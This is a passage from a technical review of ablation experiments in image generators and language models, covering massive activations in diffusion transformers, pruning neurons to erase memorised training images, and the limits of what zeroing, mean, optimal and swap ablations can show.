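The altered pictures kept their objects, colours and layout, but textures, eyes and hair came out badly. Zeroing the same number of random units had almost no visible effect. Gan and colleagues conclude that massive activations are crucial for local detail but have little influence on content.

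The result is striking for a change to one or two units, but the last two scores rate a picture's general appeal, so they don't distinguish a loss of detail from other kinds of damage. The evidence that the damage is specifically to detail comes from looking at the pictures.

The random control also makes a much smaller change, since an ordinary unit's value is far smaller than 150. Zeroing unit 810 also affects the other units, because each block normalises a token's values by their mean and standard deviation before using them. If the other 1,535 units have a standard deviation of 1, a value of 150 in unit 810 raises the standard deviation of the whole token to about 4. Zeroing the unit brings it back down to about 1, so the next block receives every other value at about four times its usual strength. This may cause the damage to textures, much as a missing droplet disrupted the facial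 features in the first StyleGAN.

Gan and colleagues used this damage to improve pictures. At each step, they compute one prediction with the massive units and one with those units zeroed, then push the picture away from the second. If zeroing the units affected only detail, this method should improve only detail. But when they used no other guidance, it also raised Blipscore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 66.7 to 76.5 in SD3 and from 57.6 to 80.6 in Flux. A clearer picture may be easier for the scoring network to match with a prompt, so the rise doesn't refute the claim that the units affect only detail. When they combined the method with the standard technique for making pictures follow the prompt, Blipscore fell slightly in both models.

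### Zeroing the top units everywhere

Turri and colleagues came to a different conclusion. For each picture, they ranked the units in each layer by the absolute value of their average activation over all tokens. They then compared zeroing the top k units with zeroing the bottom k, at all layers and all steps. They tested five models (FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5), generating 5,000 pictures with each from simple prompts that named a class of object.

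Zeroing the top units sharply reduced image quality and how well the images matched the prompt, while zeroing the bottom units had little effect. In models that keep separate tokens for the words of the prompt, Turri and colleagues also tested the word and image tokens separately. Zeroing the top units of the word tokens weakened the match with the prompt about as much as zeroing those of the image tokens, but reduced realism less.

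They infer that the top units represent the picture's content. The contrast with the bottom units supports this only weakly, because the bottom units have the averages closest to zero, so zeroing them tends to be a small change. Also, a badly degraded picture will fail to match any prompt, whether or not the zeroed units represented its content.

### Finding the subject and moving it

Two further experiments by Turri and colleagues are more informative because they don't destroy the picture. In the first, they sorted the image tokens into two groups using only their values in the top 12 units of one layer. They called the group with the higher activations the subject and compared it with the outline from a segmentation network.

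In FLUX.2-klein, the top 12 units reached a mean IoU of about 0.5 at the best layer. The bottom 12 stayed around 0.2, and random ones fell in between. The score averages the IoU of the subject and that of the background, so if the subject fills 30% of the picture, labelling everything as background would score 0.35. A score of 0.5 is therefore a rough match, but 12 units are enough to indicate the subject's approximate location. Turri and colleagues note that the units separate the subject from the background but don't distinguish one object from another.

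This is consistent with the finding that the prompt hardly affects massive activations, because Gan and colleagues looked at average magnitudes. A unit could average 150 for every prompt and still be at 155 on the dog and 145 on the grass.

In the second experiment, they made two pictures from the same noise with different prompts. While the second picture was forming, they replaced the values of its top units with those from the first, but only in the area where the first picture had its subject. In good examples, the subject appears in the new scene with suitable lighting and perspective. The best settings for four of the five models copied 1,024 units in the middle layers. In FLUX.1-dev that is a third of all units, which is too many to call "few channels".

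The controls weaken the case further. The table gives a score that is high only if the result resembles both pictures, after moving 1,024 top, random or bottom units within the same kind of mask:

| Model | Top units | Random units | Bottom units |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 20.1 | 14.8 | 18.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.2 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
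| SANA1.5 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 |

In Qwen-Image, the top units clearly do something the others don't. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, any 1,024 units work about as well as the top ones, so information about the subject must be spread widely across the layer. These two models are therefore poor evidence for the claim that a few units produce the whole image.

The mask matters too. Without it, moving the top units in FLUX.1-schnell turned the second picture into a near copy of the first. This doesn't show that the top units in particular contain the whole picture, because averaging all the activations of the two pictures in the same layers also gave a near copy of the first, although an even mixture should favour neither.

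### How both findings could be true

Gan and colleagues zeroed one or two "massive" units, which are far larger than the rest. Turri and colleagues zeroed the top k units of a ranking, which include ordinary units when k exceeds the number of massive ones. Detail could depend on the massive units, and content on the ordinary ones further down the ranking.

The number of layers ablated probably matters as well. Gan and colleagues zero unit 810 in one block, but its scaling factor remains high, so later blocks can add to it again and partly rebuild the activation before the end of the network. Turri and colleagues remove the activation after every block, which prevents it from recovering.

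The number of sampling steps may partly explain the disagreement. Turri and colleagues ran FLUX.1-schnell with one step and FLUX.2-klein with four, while Gan and colleagues used 28 or 50. With one step, the network has to produce the layout and the texture together, so an ablation can't damage one and spare the other by acting late. But step count can't explain the whole disagreement, since Turri and colleagues also ran FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image with 28 steps.

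The share of comparisons won measures how often a score falls, but not how far. If 51 of 100 altered pictures match their prompts slightly better and the other 49 lose their subject completely, the altered pictures still win 51% of the comparisons. Turri and colleagues instead report the score as a percentage of its original value, which would show the loss. The 0.512 on Clipscore is therefore compatible with serious damage to content in a minority of pictures, although the example pictures show none.

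### Do massive activations shape the layout early on?

A later paper, *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is relevant to the question but doesn't settle it. It repeats the conclusion about detail with the same values, 0.462 and 0.512, so these numbers aren't new evidence. The ablation still acts on one block at a time.

The new part is a schedule. Instead of zeroing the massive units at every step, Gan and colleagues multiply them by

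ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(t − 0.5)))

where t runs from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The factor is 0.998 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 0.002 at the end, so the units stay almost intact early on and all but disappear later. The stated reason is to preserve them "for global structure formation". If massive activations help to form the structure of the picture in the early steps, they do more than add detail, and the disagreement with Turri and colleagues becomes much smaller.

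The evidence for this early role is indirect. In SD3, pushing pictures away from the damaged prediction gave an HPSv2.1 score of 28.65 with the schedule and 27.16 with a fixed amount of damping. The score was 23.42 with random units in place of the massive ones, and 21.84 without the method. But the 2025 paper already reported 28.65 for plain zeroing with no schedule, so it isn't clear that the schedule helps. HPSv2.1 also doesn't measure whether the layout was preserved.

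In the 2026 paper, the massive units also form recognisable maps of the picture, consistent with the rough outlines that Turri and colleagues obtained. Adding these maps to the network's other features slightly raised the score on a segmentation test, from 55.5 to 56.1. In example pictures, applying the method only to the tokens of one region sharpened that region and left the rest largely unchanged. So these units carry some information about where things are, and their effect on detail is at least partly local.

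### A test on FLUX.1-dev

Both groups worked with FLUX.1-dev, though Gan and colleagues used a modified version, so a single experiment on that model could settle most of this. It would first zero only units 154 and 1446, either in one block or in all blocks. For each choice, it would compare zeroing them in the first third of the steps, in the last third and throughout. It would then extend the zeroing to the top 12, 100 and 1,000 units in the ranking.

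People would judge content and detail separately. They could check whether the named objects are present, correctly coloured and in the right places, and then rate the textures. The researchers should report the average loss as well as the share of pictures that got worse. As a control, they would change random units by an equal total amount. As another, they would set the massive units to their typical value for that block and step instead of zero, which keeps the normalisation nearly unchanged.

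If the content survives when units 154 and 1446 are off in every block and at every step, Gan and colleagues are right about massive activations, and the collapse that Turri and colleagues saw comes from units further down the ranking. If the content suffers only when the two units are off early, they help with the layout first and the detail later. If setting the two units to their usual value leaves the pictures unharmed, they mostly provide a steady scale for the network's other units. In that case, neither group has found where the content or the detail is.

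## Does deleting neurons delete a memorised image?

Some text-to-image diffusion models can reproduce individual training images almost pixel for pixel. Given such an image's caption, the model makes the same picture from any starting noise. Memorised images are a good test of whether researchers can find where a network stores something, because the target is one known picture and they can check exactly whether the model still produces it.

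### A few neurons per image

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons behind copied training images in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 captions known to trigger copying. Some captions produce exact copies, while others produce template copies, which repeat the composition of the training image but vary details such as the pattern on a phone case.

They searched the cross-attention layers, the only layers that receive the prompt directly. These layers turn each token of the prompt into a list of values and feed a weighted mixture of the lists into every position in the picture. A neuron here is one entry in these lists. Its activation depends only on the prompt, so it has no feature map.

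Their method, NeMo, starts with a quick measure of copying. It runs a single denoising step from ten different starting noises and compares the resulting changes. For a memorised caption, these changes are similar whatever the starting noise. The score is the highest similarity between any two of them, and NeMo treats a caption as memorised if its score exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 other captions.

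NeMo then looks for neurons whose activation on the caption is unusual:

z = (a − μ)/σ

Here a is the neuron's average absolute activation over the caption's tokens, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over ordinary captions. A neuron with μ = 0.2, σ = 0.05 and a = 0.5 has a z of 6. NeMo zeroes every neuron with a z above 5 or below −5. If the copying score is still too high, it lowers this limit by 0.25, also zeroes the most active neurons in each layer, and checks the score again. Once the score is low enough, it switches the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, and leaves on any that don't bring the copying back.

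For exact copies, a median of four neurons remained. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured similarity to the training image with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, which gives identical pictures a score of 1. Zeroing the chosen neurons reduced the score from 0.83 to 0.09, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Two thirds of the exact copies depended on five neurons or fewer, and 28 captions depended on just one. Template copies took a median of 21 neurons, and a few persisted even with more than 100 zeroed.

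Other pictures hardly changed. With up to 750 of these neurons off, the FID on ordinary captions stayed close to its original value.

NeMo's last step partly explains the small counts. Suppose a copy appears only if neurons A and B are both on. NeMo starts with both off and switches A back on. The copy doesn't return, so A stays on. Switching B on as well brings the copy back, so NeMo counts B as the only memorisation neuron, although zeroing A would have worked just as well. The count is the number of neurons it takes to interrupt the copying, which can be much smaller than the number that take part in it. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

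### The same weights for different images

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 instead. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input activations. They selected weights whose scores were in the top 1% of their row and were higher for memorised captions than for an empty prompt.

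Ten different sets of ten memorised captions led to largely the same weights. Zeroing the weights found with one set also reduced copying for captions outside that set. In a further test, the model was trained on 100 images, each repeated 50 times. An extraction attack, which generates many pictures per prompt and looks for near-duplicates, recovered eight of the 100 images before the weights were zeroed and none afterwards.

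The overlap would be stronger evidence that memorised images have something in common if Chavhan and colleagues had also reported the overlap between sets of ordinary captions. Those sets might overlap just as much, because any detailed caption may activate some weights more strongly than an empty prompt does. The benefit to captions outside the set is better evidence. But if unrelated images share these weights, the weights are more likely to be part of a general mechanism for copying than to hold the details of any one picture.

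### When one neuron does hold a picture

In a simple enough network, a single neuron can store a whole image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, proved this for a denoising network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂[W₁ᵀx]₊

The brackets set negative values to zero. If the network has at least as many hidden neurons as training images, and the images are different enough from one another, one solution that training can reach gives each image xᵢ its own neuron. That neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both copies of the image, multiplied by a constant r. Without a penalty on large weights, r² = 1/(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²), where σ is the noise level. Given a noisy version of xᵢ, the network returns approximately

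‖xᵢ‖² / (‖xᵢ‖² + σ²) · xᵢ

For an image of length 10 and a noise level of 1, the output is 100/101 of the stored image. Zeroing that one neuron deletes the image because no other weights contain it. Zhang and colleagues also show that a network can store repeated images this way while learning general patterns from the rest of its data.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 shows a similar pattern. Memorised images produce a few very large activations, while other images produce more even ones. A detector based on this difference found 96% of memorised images and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. This doesn't establish that the neurons with the large activations store the picture.

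### The images come back

A later study, *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), challenges NeMo's main conclusion, and all five researchers who developed NeMo took part in it. It reports that after pruning, the model can still reproduce the images when given inputs other than the original captions. These inputs are lists of numbers, the form in which the network receives a prompt, but they don't correspond to meaningful text.

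The table gives the share of exact copies that the model could still produce. An image counts as produced if at least one of ten attempts has a similarity to it above 0.7.

| Model | Original captions | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 after NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 after Wanda | 0% | 53% |

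Before pruning, the original captions reproduced 98% of the images in v1.4. The v2.0 figures come from only 32 images, because that model memorised far fewer.

The new input might itself contain the picture, since it has 59,136 numbers and the model's compressed version of a picture has only 16,384. With a long enough search, Kowalczuk and colleagues found inputs that made the model reproduce each of 100 ordinary photographs, so they limited the search. Within the limit, they recovered between 0% and 2% of images the model had not memorised. Such images usually took about ten times as much searching as memorised ones, and even pictures the model had generated itself took about four times as much. The memorised images are so much easier to recover that the pruned network must still hold much of the information about them.

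Wanda seems to damage that information more than NeMo does. The shortest search recovered 73% of the images after NeMo but only 2% after Wanda.

More pruning helped only when it also made the model's other images much worse. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo five times, each time on inputs that still recovered memorised images after the previous round. By the fifth round it blocked all the inputs it was given, but new ones still recovered 99% of the images. Raising Wanda's share of pruned weights from 1% to 10% left only 1% of the images recoverable, but the FID on ordinary captions rose to 37.34, from 14.44 in the original model. Images generated from reworded versions of the memorised captions also got worse, probably because the pruned weights also help draw the people and objects in them.

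### A blocked route or a deleted picture?

Pruning can stop a caption from producing a memorised image either by deleting the information about the image or by breaking the link between the caption and that information. The original caption fails in both cases, so testing it can't distinguish them. If another input easily brings the image back, pruning only broke the link and the information is still in the weights. Chairs visibly remained in the GAN's conference rooms after ablation, but a memorised image can remain in the weights without appearing in any picture that users see.

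Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local. They collected 100 inputs that all reproduce the same image. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda examine, these inputs produced activations that differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different images. The two methods also chose different weights for different inputs. Wanda's choices had an average IoU below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's had an IoU of about 0.6 in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons. NeMo's IoU is higher in later layers, but this means little because it often selects nothing there, and IoU counts two empty selections as perfect agreement.

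They also point out that NeMo finds neurons in only four of seven layers, while Wanda finds weights in all seven. This is weak evidence, since NeMo searches only the cross-attention values and Wanda only the feed-forward layers, so the two methods couldn't have chosen the same weights.

The varying activations also don't show whether the 100 inputs lead to one stored picture. NeMo's neurons respond only to the prompt, and the inputs are widely scattered, so these neurons' activations would differ even if every input led to the same stored picture. In layers that process the picture itself, activations differed less across the 100 inputs than across captions of different images, especially deep in the network. The inputs may converge on one stored picture, or the activations may be similar simply because the outputs are.

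In the simple network that Zhang and colleagues analysed, many different noisy inputs activate the neuron that stores an image, so many inputs can retrieve an image stored in one place. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite that work to explain why so many inputs succeed. Their results are strong evidence that NeMo and Wanda don't delete the images, but weaker evidence that no small set of weights holds an image, since a better method might still find one.

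### Is blocking the caption enough?

Pruning may be enough protection for a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only written prompts. Its users can't supply arbitrary lists of numbers, and finding inputs that work requires full access to the model. An existing attack that searches for working prompts made of real text recovered none of the images after pruning. NeMo takes about 14 seconds per exact copy and doesn't slow image generation. Kowalczuk and colleagues accept that pruning is a useful first layer of protection.

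Many other methods also only block the output. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists several that change the prompt or the guidance while the model runs. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, describe one that steers each picture away from the training image. Anyone with their own copy of the model can switch these methods off, but pruning is built into the released weights.

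But people who download the weights can give the network any input they like, so blocking the caption is poor protection for a private or copyrighted image. It also doesn't satisfy someone's legal right to have their data deleted, because the model still holds the image even if nobody retrieves it.

### Changing all the weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested a remedy that retrains the whole network. For each memorised image, they used a model pruned with NeMo to make substitutes with similar content but different details. They then trained the network to produce these substitutes from the inputs that had reproduced the original, mixing in ordinary images to preserve quality.

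After five training passes over the 112 exact copies in Stable Diffusion v1.4, other inputs recovered only 2% of them. In v2.0, 6% of the images remained recoverable. The FID of v1.4 improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Training takes two to three hours on one graphics card.

Two methods for erasing whole concepts did much worse, leaving 97% and 98% of the images recoverable. SISS, a method for unlearning individual images, left 39%. Training small added matrices instead of all the weights also failed, even after 50 passes. Kowalczuk and colleagues take this as further evidence that memorisation is spread through the network, though it may only mean that this restricted kind of training can't make the necessary change.

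*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) prunes the attention heads that contribute least at low noise and then retrains the rest. This is meant to reduce the network's capacity to memorise, so the method doesn't require finding where a particular image is stored.

The full retraining makes the pictures somewhat worse in a way that FID doesn't detect. A network that predicts human preferences ranked pictures from five versions of the model, with 1 as the best rank. The original averaged 2.61, the NeMo version 2.97 and the retrained one 3.19. One more training pass on ordinary images improved the retrained model's average to 2.74 and left 3% of the memorised images recoverable.

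The 2% also depends on how thorough the search is. When Kowalczuk and colleagues started from random inputs and searched twice as long, they recovered 29% of the images from the retrained model. Using longer searches during retraining as well reduced this to 5%. In a similar test of the original model, a search of that length recovered 8% of images the model had never memorised, so the remaining 5% may not be evidence of memorisation.

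## What does an ablation establish about the inside of a model?

Zeroing a few neurons can stop a caption from producing a memorised image without deleting the image from the network, so the result can mislead. A phrase such as "the tree units" can also mislead, because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

### Five claims about a set of units

Suppose researchers set 20 units to zero and the trees in a picture disappear. The table lists five claims they might make, the evidence each needs, and what Bau and colleagues found in the church generator.

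| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the church generator |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing these units to this value changes the output | The same random inputs, run with and without the change | Tree pixels fall by 53.3% |
| The units are necessary for the object | The object disappears under any reasonable replacement value | Nearly half of the tree pixels remain |
| The units are sufficient for the object | The object appears when the units are active in places that lacked it | Door units add doors to buildings but not to the sky |
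| The units represent the object | Their activations follow the object across varied pictures, and changing them changes little else | Tree units match trees, and the buildings stay |
| No other units represent it | No set of the remaining units can produce the object | Not true of trees, since switching off more units removes more of them |

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Observation, the lowest rung, supports claims that two things occur together, and intervention, the middle rung, supports claims that changing one changes the other. The top rung concerns single cases, such as whether a particular tree would have vanished from an image if certain units had been off. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on the next. They write that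 ablating a group of components in a language model and seeing the behaviour change is "not yet a unique localisation".

Some counterfactual questions are easy to answer for image generators, because researchers can rerun the same random input with the units off and see how the image changes. But the answer holds only for the ablation they ran. They can't infer from zeroing the units what halving the activations would do.

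Even a well-run ablation is usually consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. The church units might draw trees, or they might draw leafy texture, which is found mostly on trees in church photographs. In either case, ablating the units would make the trees disappear.

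*Causal Abstraction* (2023) formalizes the limits of ablation. It treats an ablation study as a causal model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the chosen part is intact. Because the switch records only whether the part is intact, the study can show that the part matters but not what the part computes.

### Two units that can each draw a window

A unit can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose units A and B both have an activation of 4 where a bedroom has a window, and the later layers draw the window if the two activations sum to at least some threshold. The table shows what happens with thresholds of 3 and 6.

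| Unit A | Unit B | Sum | Window if the threshold is 3 | Window if the threshold is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

With a threshold of 3, switching off either unit alone changes nothing, but switching off both removes the window. Each unit is sufficient to produce the window but not necessary, so a researcher who tests units one at a time will miss both.

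With a threshold of 6, by contrast, each unit is necessary but not sufficient. Removing either one removes the window, and neither can draw a window alone.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these two arrangements an OR gate and an AND gate, and point out that each kind of test finds the units in only one of them. Switching units off one at a time finds both units in the AND gate, while switching them on one at a time, starting from a picture without a window, finds both units in the OR gate.

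Philosophers had discussed the OR case long before. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

Testing every combination is the complete solution, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples. Mueller recommends forcing units on where they are inactive, as well as switching them off where they are active. The causal search in the first GAN experiments did both, so it could find units A and B, because forcing either one on adds a window.

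Mueller also tempers this concern, noting that as of 2024 nobody had shown fully redundant components of this kind in a large language model. Usually the effects of several components add up, so each ablation has a small effect that a large enough sample would reveal. In a generator, switching off one of the 65 sofa units might shrink the average sofa slightly, and measurements over thousands of pictures could detect the change.

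Mueller argues that some kinds of feature may be more redundant than others, which would bias the results of a method that misses redundant units. If generators spread an essential object over more units than an optional one, testing units one at a time would fail most often on the essential objects.

Chains of units cause a different problem, because dependence at each link does not guarantee dependence across the whole chain. A hiker who ducks under a rolling boulder survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a window may depend on a unit in layer4, and that unit may depend on one in layer3, yet switching off the layer3 unit may leave the window in place. This could happen if the layer3 unit also drives another unit that suppresses windows, and the layer4 unit is needed only to counter that suppression. Researchers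 who trace an object back through the layers therefore have to test the whole chain as well as each link.

### Keeping only 20 units

The cleanest test of both necessity and sufficiency comes from the other half of the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues, which studies VGG-16, a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They removed the 512 units of its last convolutional layer one at a time and measured how much worse the network became at telling ski resorts from other scenes. They ranked the units on the training photographs and tested sets of them on separate photographs.

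| Units set to zero | Ski resort or not | Which of 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Dissection matched the top four units with snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 units leaves the network barely better than guessing at recognizing ski resorts, so it needs them for this task. Keeping only those 20 preserves 27.7 of the original 31.4 points above guessing, or 88%, so they are also nearly sufficient. Results for the other scene types are similar. Removing each type's top 20 units reduces accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowers accuracy by an average of 3.6 points from its original level.

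The ranking came from removing units one at a time, which would have missed units A and B in the example above. This evidently did little harm here, because accuracy would have stayed high after the 20 units were removed if other units could have served the same function.

The 20 units are "sufficient" only in a narrow sense, because the layers before and after them were intact and the question had only two answers. Snow and mountains are enough to tell a ski resort from a kitchen but help little in telling a kitchen from a bathroom, which is why the last column falls to 2.1%.

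The same column helps to show whether the 20 units are specific to ski resorts. Removing them lowers accuracy over all scenes by only 0.7 points, so they aren't simply units that everything depends on. But if all 365 scene types count equally, an average drop of 0.7 points adds up to about 255 points, and ski resorts can account for at most 100. Accuracy must have fallen on other scenes too, perhaps other snowy ones. Bau and colleagues likewise describe each unit as important to a specific set of scene types.

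Neuroscientists have a stricter test for specificity, the double dissociation, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends for artificial networks. Damage to region A should impair function X but not Y, and damage to region B should impair Y but not X. In the church generator, switching off the tree units should remove trees and leave domes, and switching off the dome units should remove domes and leave trees. Without the second result, trees might just be easier to disturb than domes.

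A keep-only test is harder to carry out on a generator. Zeroing 492 of the 512 units in layer4 would give the later layers activations unlike any they received in training. If no tree appeared, that would be weak evidence about the 20 tree units. Insertion is a fairer test because the rest of the picture stays normal.

### What to put in place of an activation

An ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Zero may not be a neutral choice. If a unit's activation always lies between 2 and 9, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never normally receive.

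In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage caused by replacing an activation. The replacement deletes the information the activation carried about the particular input. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then process the input as if it were a different one, or produce incoherent results because the new value is inconsistent with all the others.

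Mean ablation and resample ablation are two common alternatives to setting a unit to zero. Mean ablation sets the unit to its average activation, which avoids extremes but can still produce impossible combinations. In Mueller's example, the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, and replacing both with their averages puts the pair at the centre, where it never is otherwise. Resample ablation copies the unit's activation from another input chosen at random, so the value is one the unit does take, but it may not fit the rest of the image.

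Li and Janson propose a fourth option, optimal ablation, which replaces a unit's value with the constant that keeps the model's output closest, on average, to the original. Any other replacement that ignores the input deletes just as much information, so they attribute its additional damage to spoofing.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. By their argument, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zero itself rather than from the loss of the component's information.

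The methods also rank the importance of components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a more careful method, which replaces the activation with one from the same sentence with different names. A perfect match would score 1. Zeroing scored 0.590, the mean 0.825, resampling 0.828 and optimal ablation 0.907.

These percentages may not hold for a GAN. If the tree units in the church generator are close to zero wherever there is no tree, zero roughly means "no tree here", and setting the units to zero causes little spoofing. Researchers can check this by plotting the units' activations in treeless pictures. Mueller makes a similar exception for sparse autoencoders, whose features are zero by default.

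Mean ablation and optimal ablation, supposedly the better methods, can be worse for removing an essential object. Suppose a window unit averages 7 in the part of the grid where bedroom windows usually are. Mean ablation sets it to 7 there, which leaves the window in place. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, because it uses the value that changes the pictures least, and nearly all of those pictures have a window. Both methods measure how much the unit contributes to the differences between bedrooms. Removing the window requires setting the unit to a value that occurs with a plain wall.

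### Swapping activations between two pictures

Such values can come from another generated picture. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) run the generator on two random inputs up to a chosen layer. They then replace the activations of a set of units U in the first picture with those from the second, and run the remaining layers to produce a hybrid of the two pictures.

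To see what a set of units affects, they repeat this for many random pairs and compute an influence map:

IM(U) = average of |hybrid picture − first picture|

The map has one value per pixel. If the swap changes a pixel's brightness by +20 in one pair and −20 in another, the value is 20, because taking absolute values keeps the two changes from cancelling. The map doesn't use a segmentation network, so labelling errors can't affect it, but it shows only where the units act, not what they draw.

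Besserve and colleagues computed a map for each unit and grouped units with similar maps. In a simple generator of faces, they found three groups, which mostly affected the background, the face and the hair respectively. When they repeated the grouping on partly different units, more than 90% of the shared units landed in the same group, but with four groups the agreement dropped considerably. Swapping the face group between two images gave the first person the second person's features and left the hair unchanged.

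In BEGAN, another face generator but a larger one, Besserve and colleagues had to swap units in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect. They also needed two layers in BigGAN, a larger generator that draws many kinds of object. When they crossed a koala with a teddy bear in BigGAN, some of the hybrids showed a teddy bear in a tree. So a weak effect from changing one layer doesn't prove that the units are unimportant.

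Swapped activations are real values, but the network may never produce them in that combination. Besserve and colleagues call a set of units modular if every pattern it takes can occur with every pattern the other units take. Swapping a modular set therefore always gives a picture that the generator could have made unaided. Window units in a bedroom generator probably aren't modular, because a bright window appears together with daylight on the floor. Besserve and colleagues argue that single units often aren't modular either, and that a group of units may be the smallest part researchers can sensibly change alone.

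Copying the window units' activations from a windowless room into a room with a window tests whether the original activations were necessary, and copying them the other way tests whether they are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using well-matched pairs of inputs for language models because the two inputs differ in only one respect, so swapping activations identifies the components that deal with that difference.

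For an essential object, it is hard to find a donor picture that lacks the object. If only one generated bedroom in a hundred lacks a window, a random donor will nearly always have one, and the swap will replace one window with another. Researchers would have to generate thousands of bedrooms and pick out the few without windows. Those few may differ from the rest in other ways, such as showing a close-up of the bed.

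### When the rest of the network compensates

An ablation can also understate what a component does, because later components may partly make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct word's score.

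Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda replaced heads' outputs with those from unrelated text and found self-repair in many later layers, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score of the correct word rose when they removed a head that had been supporting it.

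Some of this needs no active response at all. Before computing the scores, the model divides its activations by a factor S that grows with their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller and S with them, so everything that remains gets a boost. If S′ is the factor after the ablation, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × direct effect

If the original score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is only 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may explain around 30% of self-repair. Rescaling also depends on the replacement value. For one head they examined, on the words where its direct effect was largest, zeroing reduced S every time and resampling reduced it about 91% of the time.

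The Progressive GAN has a similar rescaling step, which keeps the average squared activation at each position constant. If 20 window units have activations of 5 and the other 492 units have activations of 1, zeroing the 20 makes the others 42% larger after rescaling. Any information about the window in those 492 units is therefore amplified. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps chairs or bedroom windows survive ablation.

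Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that other components become active after an ablation. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differed in one fact, one true and one false, and asked which was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to a range of values instead of just removing them.

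Let a be a core neuron's activation on the true statement, a′ its activation on the false one, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with a value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its activation for the opposite statement. If the activations for the original and opposite statements are 6 and 2, zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. This pushes the neuron twice as far from the midpoint as the opposite statement would, rather than removing the signal. If the activations are 4.5 and 3.5, zeroing gives a dose of −8. The same ablation is therefore a different intervention for every pair of statements, which could explain much of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

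Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution of a later component follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes 1 − 2 = −1 in the untouched model, so it works against the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1. It follows the same rule in both cases: it offsets the core neuron's effect, and after the ablation there is less to offset. An experimenter who compared only its contributions before and after the ablation would wrongly conclude that the component had switched to helping. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

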